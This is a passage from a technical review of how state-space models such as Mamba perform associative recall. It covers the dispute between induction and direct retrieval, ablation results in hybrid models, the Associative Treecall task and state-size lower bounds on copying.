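SSMs have no attention heads to score in this way, so Bajaj and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to the probability of the right token, then removed the highest-scoring channels. The table shows how much serial recall fell, in per cent. Negative numbers mean it rose.

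| Model | Channels removed | Highest-scoring channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 67.8 | −91.7 |
| | 5% | 98.4 | 6.2 |
| | 10% | 94.2 | 58.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11.2 | 35.7 |
| | 5% | 92.6 | 11.0 |
| | 10% | 90.4 | 38.5 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1% | −17.2 | 9.6 |
| | 5% | 68.2 | 43.2 |
| | 10% | 96.9 | 58.9 |

In both Mamba models, removing the highest-scoring 5% of channels does far more damage than removing a random 5%. The results at 1% are erratic. Removing random channels nearly doubled Mamba-130M's recall, and in the other two models it did more damage than removing the selected ones.

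Even the clear results provide little evidence about whether SSMs use induction. The Transformer heads qualified because of what they attend to, which is a property of the mechanism, whereas the SSM channels qualified because they raised the probability of the right answer. Removing such channels would hurt recall under direct retrieval too. Bajaj and colleagues say they don't claim a one-to-one equivalence between these channels and induction heads. RecurrentGemma also has attention layers, so only two of the three recurrent models show what an SSM can do without attention.

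### Retrieval in hybrid models

Hybrid models such as RecurrentGemma have both attention and recurrent layers, and those that researchers have examined rely overwhelmingly on attention for retrieval.

Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, gave the two-billion-parameter version of RecurrentGemma a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find a piece of information hidden in a long text. With all attention heads switched off, the model failed completely, although the general quality of its text suffered only modestly. With 2 of 10 heads left on, retrieval was almost as good as before.

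Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, extended the work to a larger RecurrentGemma and to Jamba-Mini-1.6, a hybrid with Mamba layers. Retrieval accuracy without attention was 0%, and better prompts didn't help. With only 15% of the attention heads left, retrieval stayed nearly perfect and the models kept 84% of their MMLU performance. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in these hybrids depends exclusively on attention.

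Bick and colleagues tested which of the two stages, gathering or aggregating, attention performs in Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. In nine attention heads, they set to zero only the weights that the final position uses to read from the rest of the prompt. The heads could still gather information at earlier positions, but could no longer bring it to the final position. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. Attention therefore does most of the aggregating in Zamba2. The experiment didn't disrupt gathering, so it doesn't show whether the Mamba-2 layers perform that stage.

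*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* also intervened on the layers of two hybrids one at a time and found attention dominant, both for questions about the given context and for questions about facts stored in the weights.

These experiments don't show that SSM layers are incapable of retrieval. In a hybrid, attention can handle retrieval from the start of training, so the SSM layers may never learn it, and deleting attention afterwards gives them no chance to. Falcon-Mamba has no attention and can still look up the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The hybrids suggest that retrieval, particularly its second stage, is easier to learn in attention layers than in SSM layers.

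Bick and colleagues tested this more directly by putting attention into an SSM. They built a version of Llamba by distilling each layer separately, without the later stage that trains the layers to work together. It scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then replaced one layer at a time with the original from Llama. Most replacements barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but replacing layer 17 raised it to 50%. Replacing only the aggregate head they had found in the pruned Llama raised it to 44%, and a second head in the same layer accounted for the rest of the gain.

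One head can make up about a third of the gap, but the finished Llamba scores 60.7% without any attention. This suggests that the aggregate head is missing partly because the layers were distilled in isolation, and that an SSM can learn to do much of what that head does when all the layers train together.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) bases a distillation method on this finding. It ranks the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much performance on the dictionary task drops when each is removed, keeps the top ones, and distils the others into SSM heads. It reports that a hybrid with only 2% of the attention heads reaches over 95% of the teacher's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks.

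In a version that kept 20 attention heads, 11 of them were critical, meaning that removing any one lowered accuracy on the dictionary task below 70%. Only 5 of the 492 SSM heads were critical. The method selects attention heads for their role in retrieval, so it is unsurprising that many are critical. But the five SSM heads show that a hybrid can depend on its SSM heads for retrieval even when it has kept the Transformer's best heads for the task.

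## Whether the dispute is about definitions or about facts

In the third version of Arora and colleagues' paper, the abstract says that Mamba implements induction, while an appendix still says that one-layer SSMs, including Mamba, learn direct retrieval. The measurements behind the two statements don't conflict. In most of the trained models, one Mamba layer joins C and 3 in its convolution and then looks up the pair in its state. Whether this counts as induction depends on how one defines the term.

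### Three definitions of induction

Olsson and colleagues admitted that their earlier work had been vague about what an induction head was. They had used one name for several behaviours and mechanisms that they found tended to occur together. They then defined induction heads by their behaviour, prefix matching and copying, and tested for it on random tokens so that a head couldn't pass by guessing a plausible next word.

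Attention heads meet the behavioural definition of an induction head to different degrees. In a 40-layer Transformer, a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which matched words across English, French and German, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues counted both as induction heads.

This definition is hard to apply to Mamba, which has no attention heads. We could use the attention-like matrix of its state update instead, but then nine of the ten working models of Arora and colleagues fail both parts of the test if we take it literally. The final C reads the pair from F when it should read from the 3, and the models raise the probability of 3 instead of F, the token they read from. If we use the fuller matrix that includes the convolution, some of the weight on F moves back to the 3, and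 the models might pass.

The first versions of Arora and colleagues' paper use a stricter definition, which requires an earlier layer to have stored the key at the value's position. This excludes some heads that Olsson and colleagues would include, such as the position-based heads they found evidence for in GPT-2. Those heads pass the behavioural test even though the key, C, is never copied to the position of its value, 3.

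The third version requires only two stages, association and then retrieval, wherever they happen. Other researchers have not necessarily adopted this change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, from November 2025, still introduces induction heads as a mechanism "in two-layer transformers".

The table shows how each definition classifies four cases.

| | A head matches a prefix and copies | Key stored at the value between layers | Association, then retrieval |
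|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Induction | Induction | Induction |
| Based | Probably induction, if linear attention counts | Induction | Induction |
| Mamba with convolutions | Unclear | Direct retrieval | Induction |
| Gather-and-aggregate | Not as described | Not strictly, as the pieces meet at the segment's end | Induction |

Some of these entries are inferences from how the mechanisms work. Arora and colleagues themselves call gather-and-aggregate "induction-like". The entry for Mamba changes from column to column even though the model and measurements are the same, so at least this part of the dispute is about definitions.

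### What a recurrent model must have stored

The two-stage definition can also be too generous. If any association before retrieval counts, every purely recurrent model that solves AR performs induction.

Just before such a model reads the final C in A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, it no longer has the string, only its states and the last few inputs to its convolutions. The next token could be A, C, F or D, so the model must be able to answer 2, 3, 9 or 1. Two lists that pair the same tokens differently must leave different contents in memory, or the model would give the same answers for both. Whatever the mechanism, the model has stored information about the pairs before the query arrives.

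A Transformer doesn't have to do this, because it keeps a record of every token. The position-based heads in GPT-2 connect C with 3 only after the query arrives, by finding the earlier C and moving one position forward.

The definition needs a further condition to distinguish between recurrent models, for instance that the model joins the key and the value at an identifiable position before storing them. The nine Mamba models meet this condition at F. We don't know whether the one-layer Mamba that Okpekpe and Orvieto trained without a convolution meets it, and this is a question of fact that a better definition won't resolve. That model solves the task, so its state must hold the pairs, but no experiment has shown how the pairs get into the state.

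### Two token mixers in one block

Much of the disagreement about Mamba comes from where its layers begin and end. A Mamba block contains two token mixers, a convolution and a state update, while Based has close counterparts of both in separate layers. A test between layers can therefore detect the joined pair in Based but not in Mamba, because a Mamba block adds its result to the residual stream only after both steps.

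If we split each Mamba block after its convolution and called the two halves layers, an intervention between them would find the joined pair, as long as we also tested the position of F. Mamba would then count as performing induction over two layers. If we instead treated both layers of Based as one block, restoring the query after that block would recover the answer, and we would conclude that Based retrieves directly. Neither change in labels affects what the models compute. Arora and colleagues in effect ran their old test at a new boundary when they restored the output of Mamba's convolution.

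Comparisons of depth have the same problem. One-layer Based fails at AR and one-layer Mamba succeeds, but Mamba has two token mixers in that one layer and Based has only one. If we count token mixers, it is fairer to compare one-layer Mamba, which reached 96.25%, with two-layer Based, which reached 99.06% at its best.

The stricter definition still reflects a real difference in what later layers can use, even if "direct retrieval" is a misleading name for it. In attention and Based, the joined pair is in the residual stream, where any later layer can use it for something else. Mamba uses the pair within the layer, and later layers mainly receive the answer, although some of the convolution's output can also reach them through the bypass around the state.

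### What the smeared key implies for Mamba

The "smeared key" experiment by Olsson and colleagues is the best precedent for induction within one layer. Each head blends the previous token's key vector with the current one, which makes one attention layer enough for induction.

Suppose that each token's vector is one-hot and that a head gives the current token a share s of its key vector and the previous token the rest. The relevant key vectors are then

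k(first C) = s C + (1 − s) 2

k(3) = s 3 + (1 − s) C

The query vector for the final C scores s at the first C and 1 − s at the 3. At s = 0.5, the two scores are equal, so the head gives both positions the same weight. At s = 0.1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. If the head multiplies them by 10 before the softmax, the weight on the 3 is e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight on the first C. At s = 0, every position has only the previous token's key vector, and the one-layer Mamba construction stores 3 under C in the same way.

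Olsson and colleagues predicted that one-layer models with the smeared key would acquire in-context learning. When the models did, the researchers took this as evidence that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large improvement in in-context learning, but they warned that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

They also say that a single attention layer can implement induction heads in the modified Transformer. If we accept that, the number of layers can't be the reason to exclude Mamba. Its lack of ordinary attention can't be the reason either, unless we also exclude Based, which Arora and colleagues have always counted as performing induction. Storing the pair at F, one token after the 3, doesn't change which pairs the model can recall, though we could still insist that the pair must be joined at the 3.

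A smaller difference is that the smeared key changes only the key vectors, so the value vector at the 3 still contains only 3. Mamba's convolution comes before the rest of the state update, so it also blends the values the layer stores. The layer then has to keep the key and the value apart, for instance in different channels. This makes Mamba's version messier, but it still has the same two steps.

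### Joining neighbours regardless of content

The best reply is that a convolution doesn't associate particular tokens with each other. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it combines tokens at set distances whatever they are, joining 2 with C as readily as C with 3. Arora and colleagues call it a "fixed input-unaware transformation" and suggest that it may be unsuitable when the distance between key and value varies. On this view, Mamba has learnt where values appear in the AR test but not which token belongs to which key. An attention head computes its weights from the input, so it could in principle join tokens because of what they are.

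But the first step in the standard Transformer circuit doesn't depend on content either. The previous-token head attends to the preceding position, whichever token is there. Content matters only in the second step, which finds a match for the query, and Mamba's state update also depends on content. A definition of induction that required the first step to depend on content would exclude the standard circuit, along with Based and the smeared key.

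Mamba's first step also depends partly on content. The layer computes the write vector and the step size from the output of the convolution, so it can learn to store the pair C with 3 strongly and ignore an accidental pair such as 3 with F. In a deep model, the convolution also acts on vectors that earlier layers have processed, so two neighbouring vectors could represent much more than two neighbouring tokens.

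The reply identifies a limit on distance. If a key and its value are too far apart for Mamba's convolution to cover both, the model must either use its state for the first step or fail. We can test this prediction whatever we call the mechanism.

Heads that pass the behavioural test in large Transformers can also do more than match identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues gave a 40-layer model lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, one head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. If Mamba's convolution and state could match only identical tokens, that would be a substantial difference, but the AR experiments don't test this because each query repeats its key exactly.

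### How far a mechanism can be tied to particular units

Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would still have to find the parts of a model that meet it. Jiang and Zhang studied how reliably this can be done in SSMs, using a phenomenon they call the state sink. In Mamba models, the step size Δ tends to be unusually large at boundaries, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text. This resembles the attention sink in Transformers, where heads put much of their attention on the first token.

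They first looked for heads in Mamba-2 that specialise in the opening marker. They compared each head's average Δ activation on a type of token with its average on other tokens, and selected the heads that exceeded a threshold for the opening marker alone. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, this selected about 5% of the heads. For comparison, they also took the heads with the highest activations. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads.

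The table shows how much suppressing each set's output increased the loss, in nats, compared with suppressing random sets of the same size. An increase of one nat divides the average probability of the right token by about 2.7. "Start" means the first eight tokens after the opening marker, and "breaks" means predictions of a line break.

| Heads suppressed | 1.3B, start | 1.3B, breaks | 2.7B, start | 2.7B, breaks |
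|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the probe | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Highest activations | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Probe set without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest-activation set without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The second set mattered at least as much as the first in all four columns. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the probe had found a circuit but not the only one. This is convincing evidence that a probe can miss important heads, but weaker evidence that two separate circuits do the same job, because the last column is the only one where both sets still have an effect without the heads they share. At the start of the text in the larger model, the second set's effect comes almost entirely from the 13 shared heads.

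Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the signal they used to select the heads was responsible for the effect. Changing the Δ input of the selected heads altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads matter, but their effect seems to depend little on the part of Δ that varies with the current token. The Mamba-2 intervention left a learned constant in Δ, so it doesn't show that these heads could work without Δ. Other experiments have found large effects from Δ. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz changed whether a model could recall a phone number by swapping the Δ values at the number's ten digits.

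The selected heads matter for retrieval, but the state sink is not a mechanism for AR. Suppressing these heads in the larger Mamba-2 reduced success on a needle-in-a-haystack test at 1,024 tokens from 30 of 30 trials to none, while suppressing a control set of other heads with similarly strong Δ activity left retrieval intact. In the original Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, suppressing either the specialised channels or the control set ended retrieval. Jiang and Zhang report that their probe identifies the important units better in the original Mamba, where channels don't share a Δ, but this test shows that retrieval there also depends on channels outside the specialised set.

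In the dispute about induction, the results matter most for claims about particular heads, such as the gather and aggregate heads that Bick and colleagues identified in Llamba, which uses Mamba-2 layers. Bick and colleagues went beyond probing by showing that removing those heads hurts a pruned model, but they didn't rule out that other heads could perform the same function. Jiang and Zhang advise finding a second set by another method and then removing the parts that the two sets don't share.

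The interventions on Mamba's convolution are less vulnerable to this problem because Arora and colleagues restored the convolution's whole output at one position instead of selecting channels within it. Their conclusion about where the key's information travels therefore doesn't depend on having found the right units.

### Similar states as a measure of induction

Jiang and Zhang also found that similar activations are a poor guide to function. Another group of heads, which react to two types of boundary, responded almost identically to the opening marker and to line breaks, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). But random heads from similar depths already reached 0.82 to 0.86. Suppressing the group also had different effects from suppressing the specialised heads.

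Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use this kind of similarity to measure induction in Mamba. They give the model repeated sequences and compare its recurrent states at matching positions. The states are very similar, which they interpret as a sign that the model effectively recognizes the repeated pattern. They add that induction needs a longer context in Mamba than in a Transformer, and that it grows stronger with repetition, as the size of the state increases.

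A model that can't perform induction can produce both results. One example is plain linear attention with one-hot vectors, no convolution and no decay, which stores every token under itself. If its state is S after reading A 2 C 3 once, the state is 2S after reading the same four tokens again. The two states have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, and the second is twice as large, yet the model has no record that 3 followed C.

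The similarity is therefore correlational evidence at best. It shows that Mamba's state reflects what the model has read, but not that the model uses the state to predict the next token. Mohan and colleagues intervene on other groups of activations, but report no intervention for their induction measure. Their comparison of Mamba with a Transformer is a reason for caution, since they report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23.

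Measures based on attention also need a causal check. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) measured "induction strength" in a Transformer as the attention from the query to the right label in the context minus the attention to the wrong one. They removed the direct contribution of the first layer's heads to the output, keeping the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the second layer was supplying the answer. A comparable check for Mamba would be to corrupt the first C in a repeated sequence, restore the original state just before the second C, and see whether the model predicts 3 again.

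## Whether the task decides which mechanism is learnt

In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a model can link the two by looking one token back. Related words in ordinary text are often further apart. To see whether the mechanism depends on this layout, Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall (ATR), a recall test in which the distance between key and value varies.

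### How the grammar generates a string

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates ATR strings. Each of its rules replaces one placeholder with a sequence of tokens and placeholders, and the generator applies rules until only tokens are left. When several rules could apply, it picks one at random.

In these experiments, every rule ends with a token called the head, which is the parent of the other tokens in the rule. If the rule contains a placeholder, the head of whatever replaces it is also a child of the rule's head. Arora and colleagues modelled this on natural language, where the head of a phrase determines what type of phrase it is.

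Here is an invented grammar with two placeholders, S and N:

S → e N (head of S)

N → a g (head of N)

N → h (head of N)

Suppose that the head of S is m in 60% of strings and r in the other 40%, and that the head of N is always k. The generator starts with S, draws m as the head and gets e N m. If it then applies the second rule to N, the string is e a g k m, and if it applies the third, the string is e h k m.

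The test repeats one child at the end, and the model must give its parent. After e a g k m, the right answer is m if the repeated child is e, and k if it is a. The child is the key, the parent is the value, and the repeated child is the query.

| Child | Parent | Distance in e a g k m | Distance in e h k m |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | m | 4 | 3 |
| a | k | 2 | not in the string |
| g | k | 1 | not in the string |
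| h | k | not in the string | 1 |
| k | m | 1 | 1 |

A model that always looked one token ahead of the key would be right about g, h and k but wrong about e and a. No other fixed distance works either. The same rule produced e and m, but the distance from e to m differs between the two strings because it depends on what replaced the N between them.

The real grammars have 40 placeholders, 20 or 8,192 different tokens, and rules of up to five or ten symbols. Each placeholder has a random depth from 1 to 10 and can introduce only deeper ones, so no phrase contains another of its own kind and every string is finite.

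### Guessing from the grammar

In AR, what a model learns about one string doesn't help with the pairs in the next. In ATR, the grammar stays the same across strings, so a model can store part of the answer in its weights. In the invented grammar, e appears only in the rule for S, so a model that ignores the string and answers m whenever the query is e will be right 60% of the time. It will do better if it checks whether m or r appears in the string.

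Neither trick needs the earlier e. If we corrupt the key, changing e a g k m to t a g k m, the final e still makes m a likely answer, so the probability of the right answer stays well above zero.

An early variant of the test was too easy for a similar reason. Arora and colleagues asked for a token's rightmost sibling instead of its parent, and almost every model exceeded 80% accuracy at every width. The exceptions were one-layer Based and BaseConv, which have only a local convolution. A model can often answer without working out the string's structure, because the rules often fix which siblings a token has and the rightmost sibling can be the query token itself.

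### Most models keep their mechanism

In the easiest setting, with 20 tokens and rules of up to five symbols, Mamba matches or beats every other model, including attention, which reaches 96.25% at width 256.

Interventions between the layers give similar results on ATR to those on AR. Attention and Based store the child at the parent's position, and a later layer looks it up there. Mamba and Hyena show no sign of this intermediate step. Arora and colleagues state in their abstract that all architectures learn the same mechanism as on AR, but "most" would be safer, because BaseConv and H3 had barely learnt AR and so had no mechanism to carry over. On ATR, BaseConv performs induction and H3 retrieves directly.

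The SSMs that retrieve directly do so in different layers depending on the number of tokens. With 8,192 tokens they tend to retrieve in layer 1, and with 20 they use a mixture of layers.

One-layer models fit this pattern less well on ATR than on AR. Mamba still does well with one layer, while attention falls from 96.25% to 74.69% at width 256. One-layer attention fails at AR altogether. It probably does better on ATR because it can guess many parents from the grammar, which would make ATR accuracy a poorer measure of recall than AR accuracy.

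Attention also seems to join the pair differently on ATR. On AR, attention needs position embeddings to find the preceding token, but on ATR it does better without them at the smaller widths. A head that has to collect a phrase's children at its parent can't rely on a fixed offset, so it presumably uses the tokens themselves. Arora and colleagues take ATR as evidence that a single attention head can join tokens regardless of their positions.

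Mamba's result is harder to interpret. Mamba could join and look up the pair inside one layer, as on AR, but its convolution reaches back only three tokens, and many parents are further away. For those pairs, a one-layer Mamba must either join the two in its state or rely on the grammar.

### Mamba without its convolution

Without its short convolution, two-layer Mamba fails on AR but reaches 93.4% on ATR at width 256. This is slightly above Based at 92.2% and BaseConv at 89.7%, both of which have convolutions.

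The mechanism also changes. When Arora and colleagues corrupted the key, restoring the input of layer 1 at the value's position recovered the answer, as it does in a two-layer Transformer. The state update is the only token mixer left in this model, so layer 0 must have used its state to carry the child (the key) to the position of the parent (the value), where layer 1 could access it.

This shows that a selective state update can do the first step of induction. The task alone doesn't decide the mechanism, since Mamba with a convolution finishes the retrieval within one layer on both tasks. It spreads it over two layers only when it has no convolution and the task is ATR. When the lack of a convolution rules out the one-layer solution, the task seems to decide whether training finds the two-layer one.

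### Why the two tasks might differ

It is surprising that the convolution-free Mamba learns ATR and not AR, because on paper AR is the easier of the two. Take a two-layer version with one-hot vectors, whose first layer halves its old content at every token. In A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, that layer then holds the first C with strength 1/2 at the 3, 1/8 at the 9 and 1/32 at the 1. Let the second layer store each token under this mixture. The final C retrieves the three values with the same strengths:

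3: 1/2

9: 1/8

1: 1/32

The query also retrieves some keys, but the answer is always a value, so the model can ignore them and answer 3. (The margins would be smaller with 8,192 symbols represented in a few hundred numbers.) The same method fails on ATR because the nearest token is always retrieved most strongly. In e a g k m, the query e would retrieve a with strength 1/2 but its own parent, m, with only 1/16.

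So limits on what the architecture can express probably don't explain the failure on AR. The following explanations are hypotheses, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between them.

I think the most plausible explanation is that a model can learn ATR in stages, lowering its loss at each one. It can first learn which parents are common, then which of them occur in the string, and finally how to find the right one. In AR, a model gains little until both steps work together. Joining C and 3 in the first layer doesn't help unless a second layer looks up the pair, which it can't do until the first layer has joined them. A convolution removes much of this difficulty because it mixes neighbouring tokens from the start.

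Vocabulary size could also matter. The easiest version of ATR has 20 tokens, which a model can keep apart in its state far more easily than the 8,192 symbols of AR.

Another possible explanation for why the state can take over the first step on ATR is the layout. A parent comes at the end of its phrase and may have several children, so it helps to summarise a stretch of text at one position. A state can do this easily, whereas AR requires it to isolate a single preceding token. But if the layout were enough, we would expect Mamba to store the child at the parent even when it has a convolution, and it doesn't.

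Fairly small experiments could test these ideas. If vocabulary is the obstacle, a convolution-free Mamba should learn AR with 20 symbols and a handful of pairs. If partial credit is what helps, the same model should fail at ATR when every string comes from a new grammar, since there would be no common parents to learn.

### Pairs held out of training

Because the grammar reveals so much about the answer, a model could achieve high accuracy on ATR by memorising query-answer pairs. To check for this in the easiest setting, Arora and colleagues included 80% of all possible pairs in training and used the other 20% only in the final test.

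Attention of width 256 reached 95.62% accuracy on pairs of the kind it had trained on and 68.12% on new ones. Mamba's best result on trained pairs was 65.00%, at width 128, the highest of any architecture except attention. Mamba's accuracy on trained pairs was unusually high relative to its accuracy on new ones, which Arora and colleagues interpret as more memorisation.

Among the other models, those that learnt induction did not consistently generalise better than those that retrieve directly. H3, which retrieves directly, did poorly on trained pairs but beat Mamba on new ones at three of the five widths, and it generalised nearly as well as attention. BaseConv learnt induction but barely generalised. Interventions on BaseConv showed induction on trained pairs and much less on new ones, whereas the other models used largely the same mechanism for both.

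Arora and colleagues conclude that induction is not more general than direct retrieval, although one would naturally expect a model that looks up pairs step by step to cope with any pair. Their conclusion seems right for these models, but I wouldn't extend it to the mechanisms themselves, because each mechanism appears in a different architecture. Comparing Mamba with and without its convolution would be fairer, since the two versions use different mechanisms on ATR but differ in only one component.

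The held-out pairs are also harder than pairs that are merely unfamiliar. If e appeared many times in training but never with m as the answer, the model may have learnt that m is wrong for e, and it must override that association when the string shows that m is the parent. Attention's drop of 27.5 percentage points suggests that even a model with a working induction mechanism combines what it looks up in the string with what it learnt in training.

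### Toy tasks and models trained on text

Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the difference between shallow models trained on synthetic tasks and language models tested on natural benchmarks. They warn that synthetic tasks may reveal mechanisms that don't carry over to language modelling, but still consider such tasks valuable for studying what an architecture can express.

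Arora and colleagues list their restriction to synthetic tasks as a limitation, and suggest that ATR may explain the induction seen in models trained on text. Text has phrases inside phrases, and related words are varying distances apart. If this structure leads a Mamba to store one token's information at another token's position, a synthetic task with the same structure should produce the same behaviour, as ATR did in the Mamba without a convolution.

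The explanation by Bick and colleagues combines several differences, which don't all support the same conclusion. Using a synthetic *test* can't be the full explanation, because they used one too. Their dictionary task had 55 sizes with 1,000 prompts each, and in Llama it depended on the same heads as the multiple-choice questions. Training on text doesn't always change the mechanism either. For neighbouring tokens, Mamba-130M does both steps in a single layer, as most of the small AR models do.

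Depth could make a difference. One convolution reaches back three tokens, but a second can pass on what the first has collected, so two layers reach six tokens and 20 layers reach 60. A deep Mamba could therefore gather a whole multiple-choice option at the option's last token using convolutions alone, but a two-layer model's reach is too short for this.

The main weakness of the ATR explanation is that the evidence for it comes from models without a convolution. Falcon-Mamba, the large SSM that learnt from text without a Transformer teacher, has convolutions. In the two-layer experiments, Mamba models with convolutions did not store the key at the value on ATR. To explain Falcon-Mamba, we would have to add either that its convolutions are too short for the distances in real text, which is reasonable, or that its depth matters, which is the explanation Bick and colleagues give.

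### The experiment that would decide

Separating the explanations would require training the same Mamba several times and changing one thing at a time. One copy would be trained only on recall of key-value pairs, another only on ATR, and a third on ordinary text, each in shallow and deep versions, with and without convolutions. The experimenter would test every model on the same recall prompts, with the value anywhere from one to perhaps 20 tokens after its key. The models trained on key-value pairs would need such gaps in their training too, or they would fail. During the tests, the experimenter would corrupt the key and restore the residual stream between every two layers, at the value, the tokens after it and the query, and would also restore the output of each convolution.

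If depth is the cause, the deep model trained only on pairs should store the key at the value, or at a later token, before another layer looks it up. If text is the cause, only the models trained on text should do so. If the ATR explanation is right, the copies trained on ATR should also behave like those trained on text. A useful control would be a model trained on text with the words of each sentence shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the phrases. If that model still stores the key at the value, phrase structure can't be the reason.

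Removing the convolution from a finished language model would not be enough, because its other layers have learnt to work with it.

No published study seems to have done this as of early October 2026. The closest is the phone book experiment by Yarden and colleagues, on two Mamba-2 models with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters. Besides swapping step sizes, they trained simple classifiers to tell the requested entry from the others, using only the vector at the last digit of each number. When a marker word preceded the entry, the classifiers worked after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten layers to reach their best performance.

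The last digit comes at least ten tokens after the name, so something that depends on the name has reached the number's position. This looks a little like a key stored at its value, but the prompt named the person before the phone book began, so the model could have compared each name as it was read and passed on only whether it matched. The classifiers detect that match and would work even if the name never left its position. Yarden and colleagues also treat such classifiers as correlational evidence, since a model may not use everything a classifier can find. They did not remove the convolutions, which could have relayed the signal over ten tokens in about four layers.

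Other studies from 2026 cover only parts of the experiment. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* trained models only on synthetic recall, and Mohan and colleagues' similarity measure doesn't test where the key goes.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which examines how the choice of position encoding affects retrieval in language models, may be the best template for further work on Mamba. It uses 29 retrieval tasks, involving people and objects or the contents of boxes, for example, that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed to separate three ways of finding an item. The experimenter runs the model on two versions of a prompt and copies the activations at one layer from the first run into the second. The study also includes a pre-training experiment on position encodings. A version that varied the convolution and the training data instead would provide much of the missing evidence on Mamba.

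## Whether mechanism, state size or training limits recall

In the AR experiments of Arora and colleagues, Mamba reaches 91.25% accuracy at width 256, while attention gets every answer right. They link this gap to the mechanism, writing that direct retrieval in SSMs has "asymptotically worse capacity than the induction solution", and cite a proof about copying in support. The gap could instead arise because Mamba's state is too small to hold all the pairs, or because the state is large enough but training fails to make good use of it.

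### The copying lower bound

The proof is in *Repeat After Me* by Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024). In their task, a model reads a random string of L tokens and then has to write it out again. The theorem covers any model that keeps a state of limited size, updates it with each token and computes its output from it. The model may have any number of parameters and any update rule. The argument is a matter of counting:

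1. Once the model has read the string, everything it writes depends only on its state. Each new token follows from the current state, and the next state follows from the current one and that token.
2. A model with M possible states can therefore write at most M different strings.
3. With an alphabet of D tokens, there are Dᴸ equally likely strings, and the model can copy at most M of them correctly.

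This gives

probability of a correct copy ≤ M / Dᴸ

A state of m bits has 2ᵐ possible values, so a model copying a random string of L letters from an alphabet of D letters fails more than half the time if m is less than L log₂ D − 1. With a 26-letter alphabet, each random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so copying 300 letters correctly at least half the time requires a state of at least about 1,409 bits.

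Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer Transformer that performs induction with several tokens as the key. Its width only needs to grow with the logarithm of L. The first layer collects the last few tokens at each position, and the second finds where the same tokens occurred before and copies the token that followed.

They then trained models with about 160 million parameters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as Transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, all the models learnt to copy them perfectly, but Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A Transformer with the position encoding from the construction remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

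The theorem can't explain this result. The best Mamba had 24 layers of width 1,024, with 32 numbers in the state of each channel. Even a single layer with 1,024 channels holds 32,768 numbers, or 524,288 bits at 16 bits per number, and 1,000 letters need only about 4,700 bits. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a model with enough memory for its context may not learn to use it.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that memory matters. The model receives a string and a query, which is a few tokens from the string, and must produce what followed those tokens. If the query comes after the string, the model has to remember the whole string, and SSMs did poorly on strings longer than those they had trained on. If the query comes first, the model can look for it while reading the string and ignore the rest, and SSMs had no trouble with longer strings. However, moving the query to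 the front affects the mechanism as well as the memory, because a model that has already read the query doesn't have to store any pairs for later.

The disadvantage also appears in models trained on text. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba with 2.8 billion.

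### What the bound implies for direct retrieval

The theorem's limit on copying applies to any model with a fixed-size state, whether it uses direct retrieval or induction. The Based model, for example, performs induction but still can't copy arbitrarily long strings, because its linear attention has a fixed state. The limit doesn't apply to models whose memory grows.

The width of the Transformer in the construction grows slowly, but the model keeps a record of every token, so its available memory grows in proportion to the length of the string. Jelassi and colleagues note that its memory use is close to the minimum that their own bound allows. Induction therefore doesn't reduce the memory that copying needs.

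*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* shows that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a number of state bits at least proportional to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size to solve AR. The paper's one-layer construction needs a state that grows at the same rate. A single layer can therefore come within a constant factor of the smallest possible state, and using two layers could not improve the rate.

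A mechanism could still waste part of the state. The simplest one-layer construction stores accidental pairs, such as F under 3, alongside the real ones. But this increases the state size needed by only a constant factor, and the trained linear models seem to learn to favour the real pairs.

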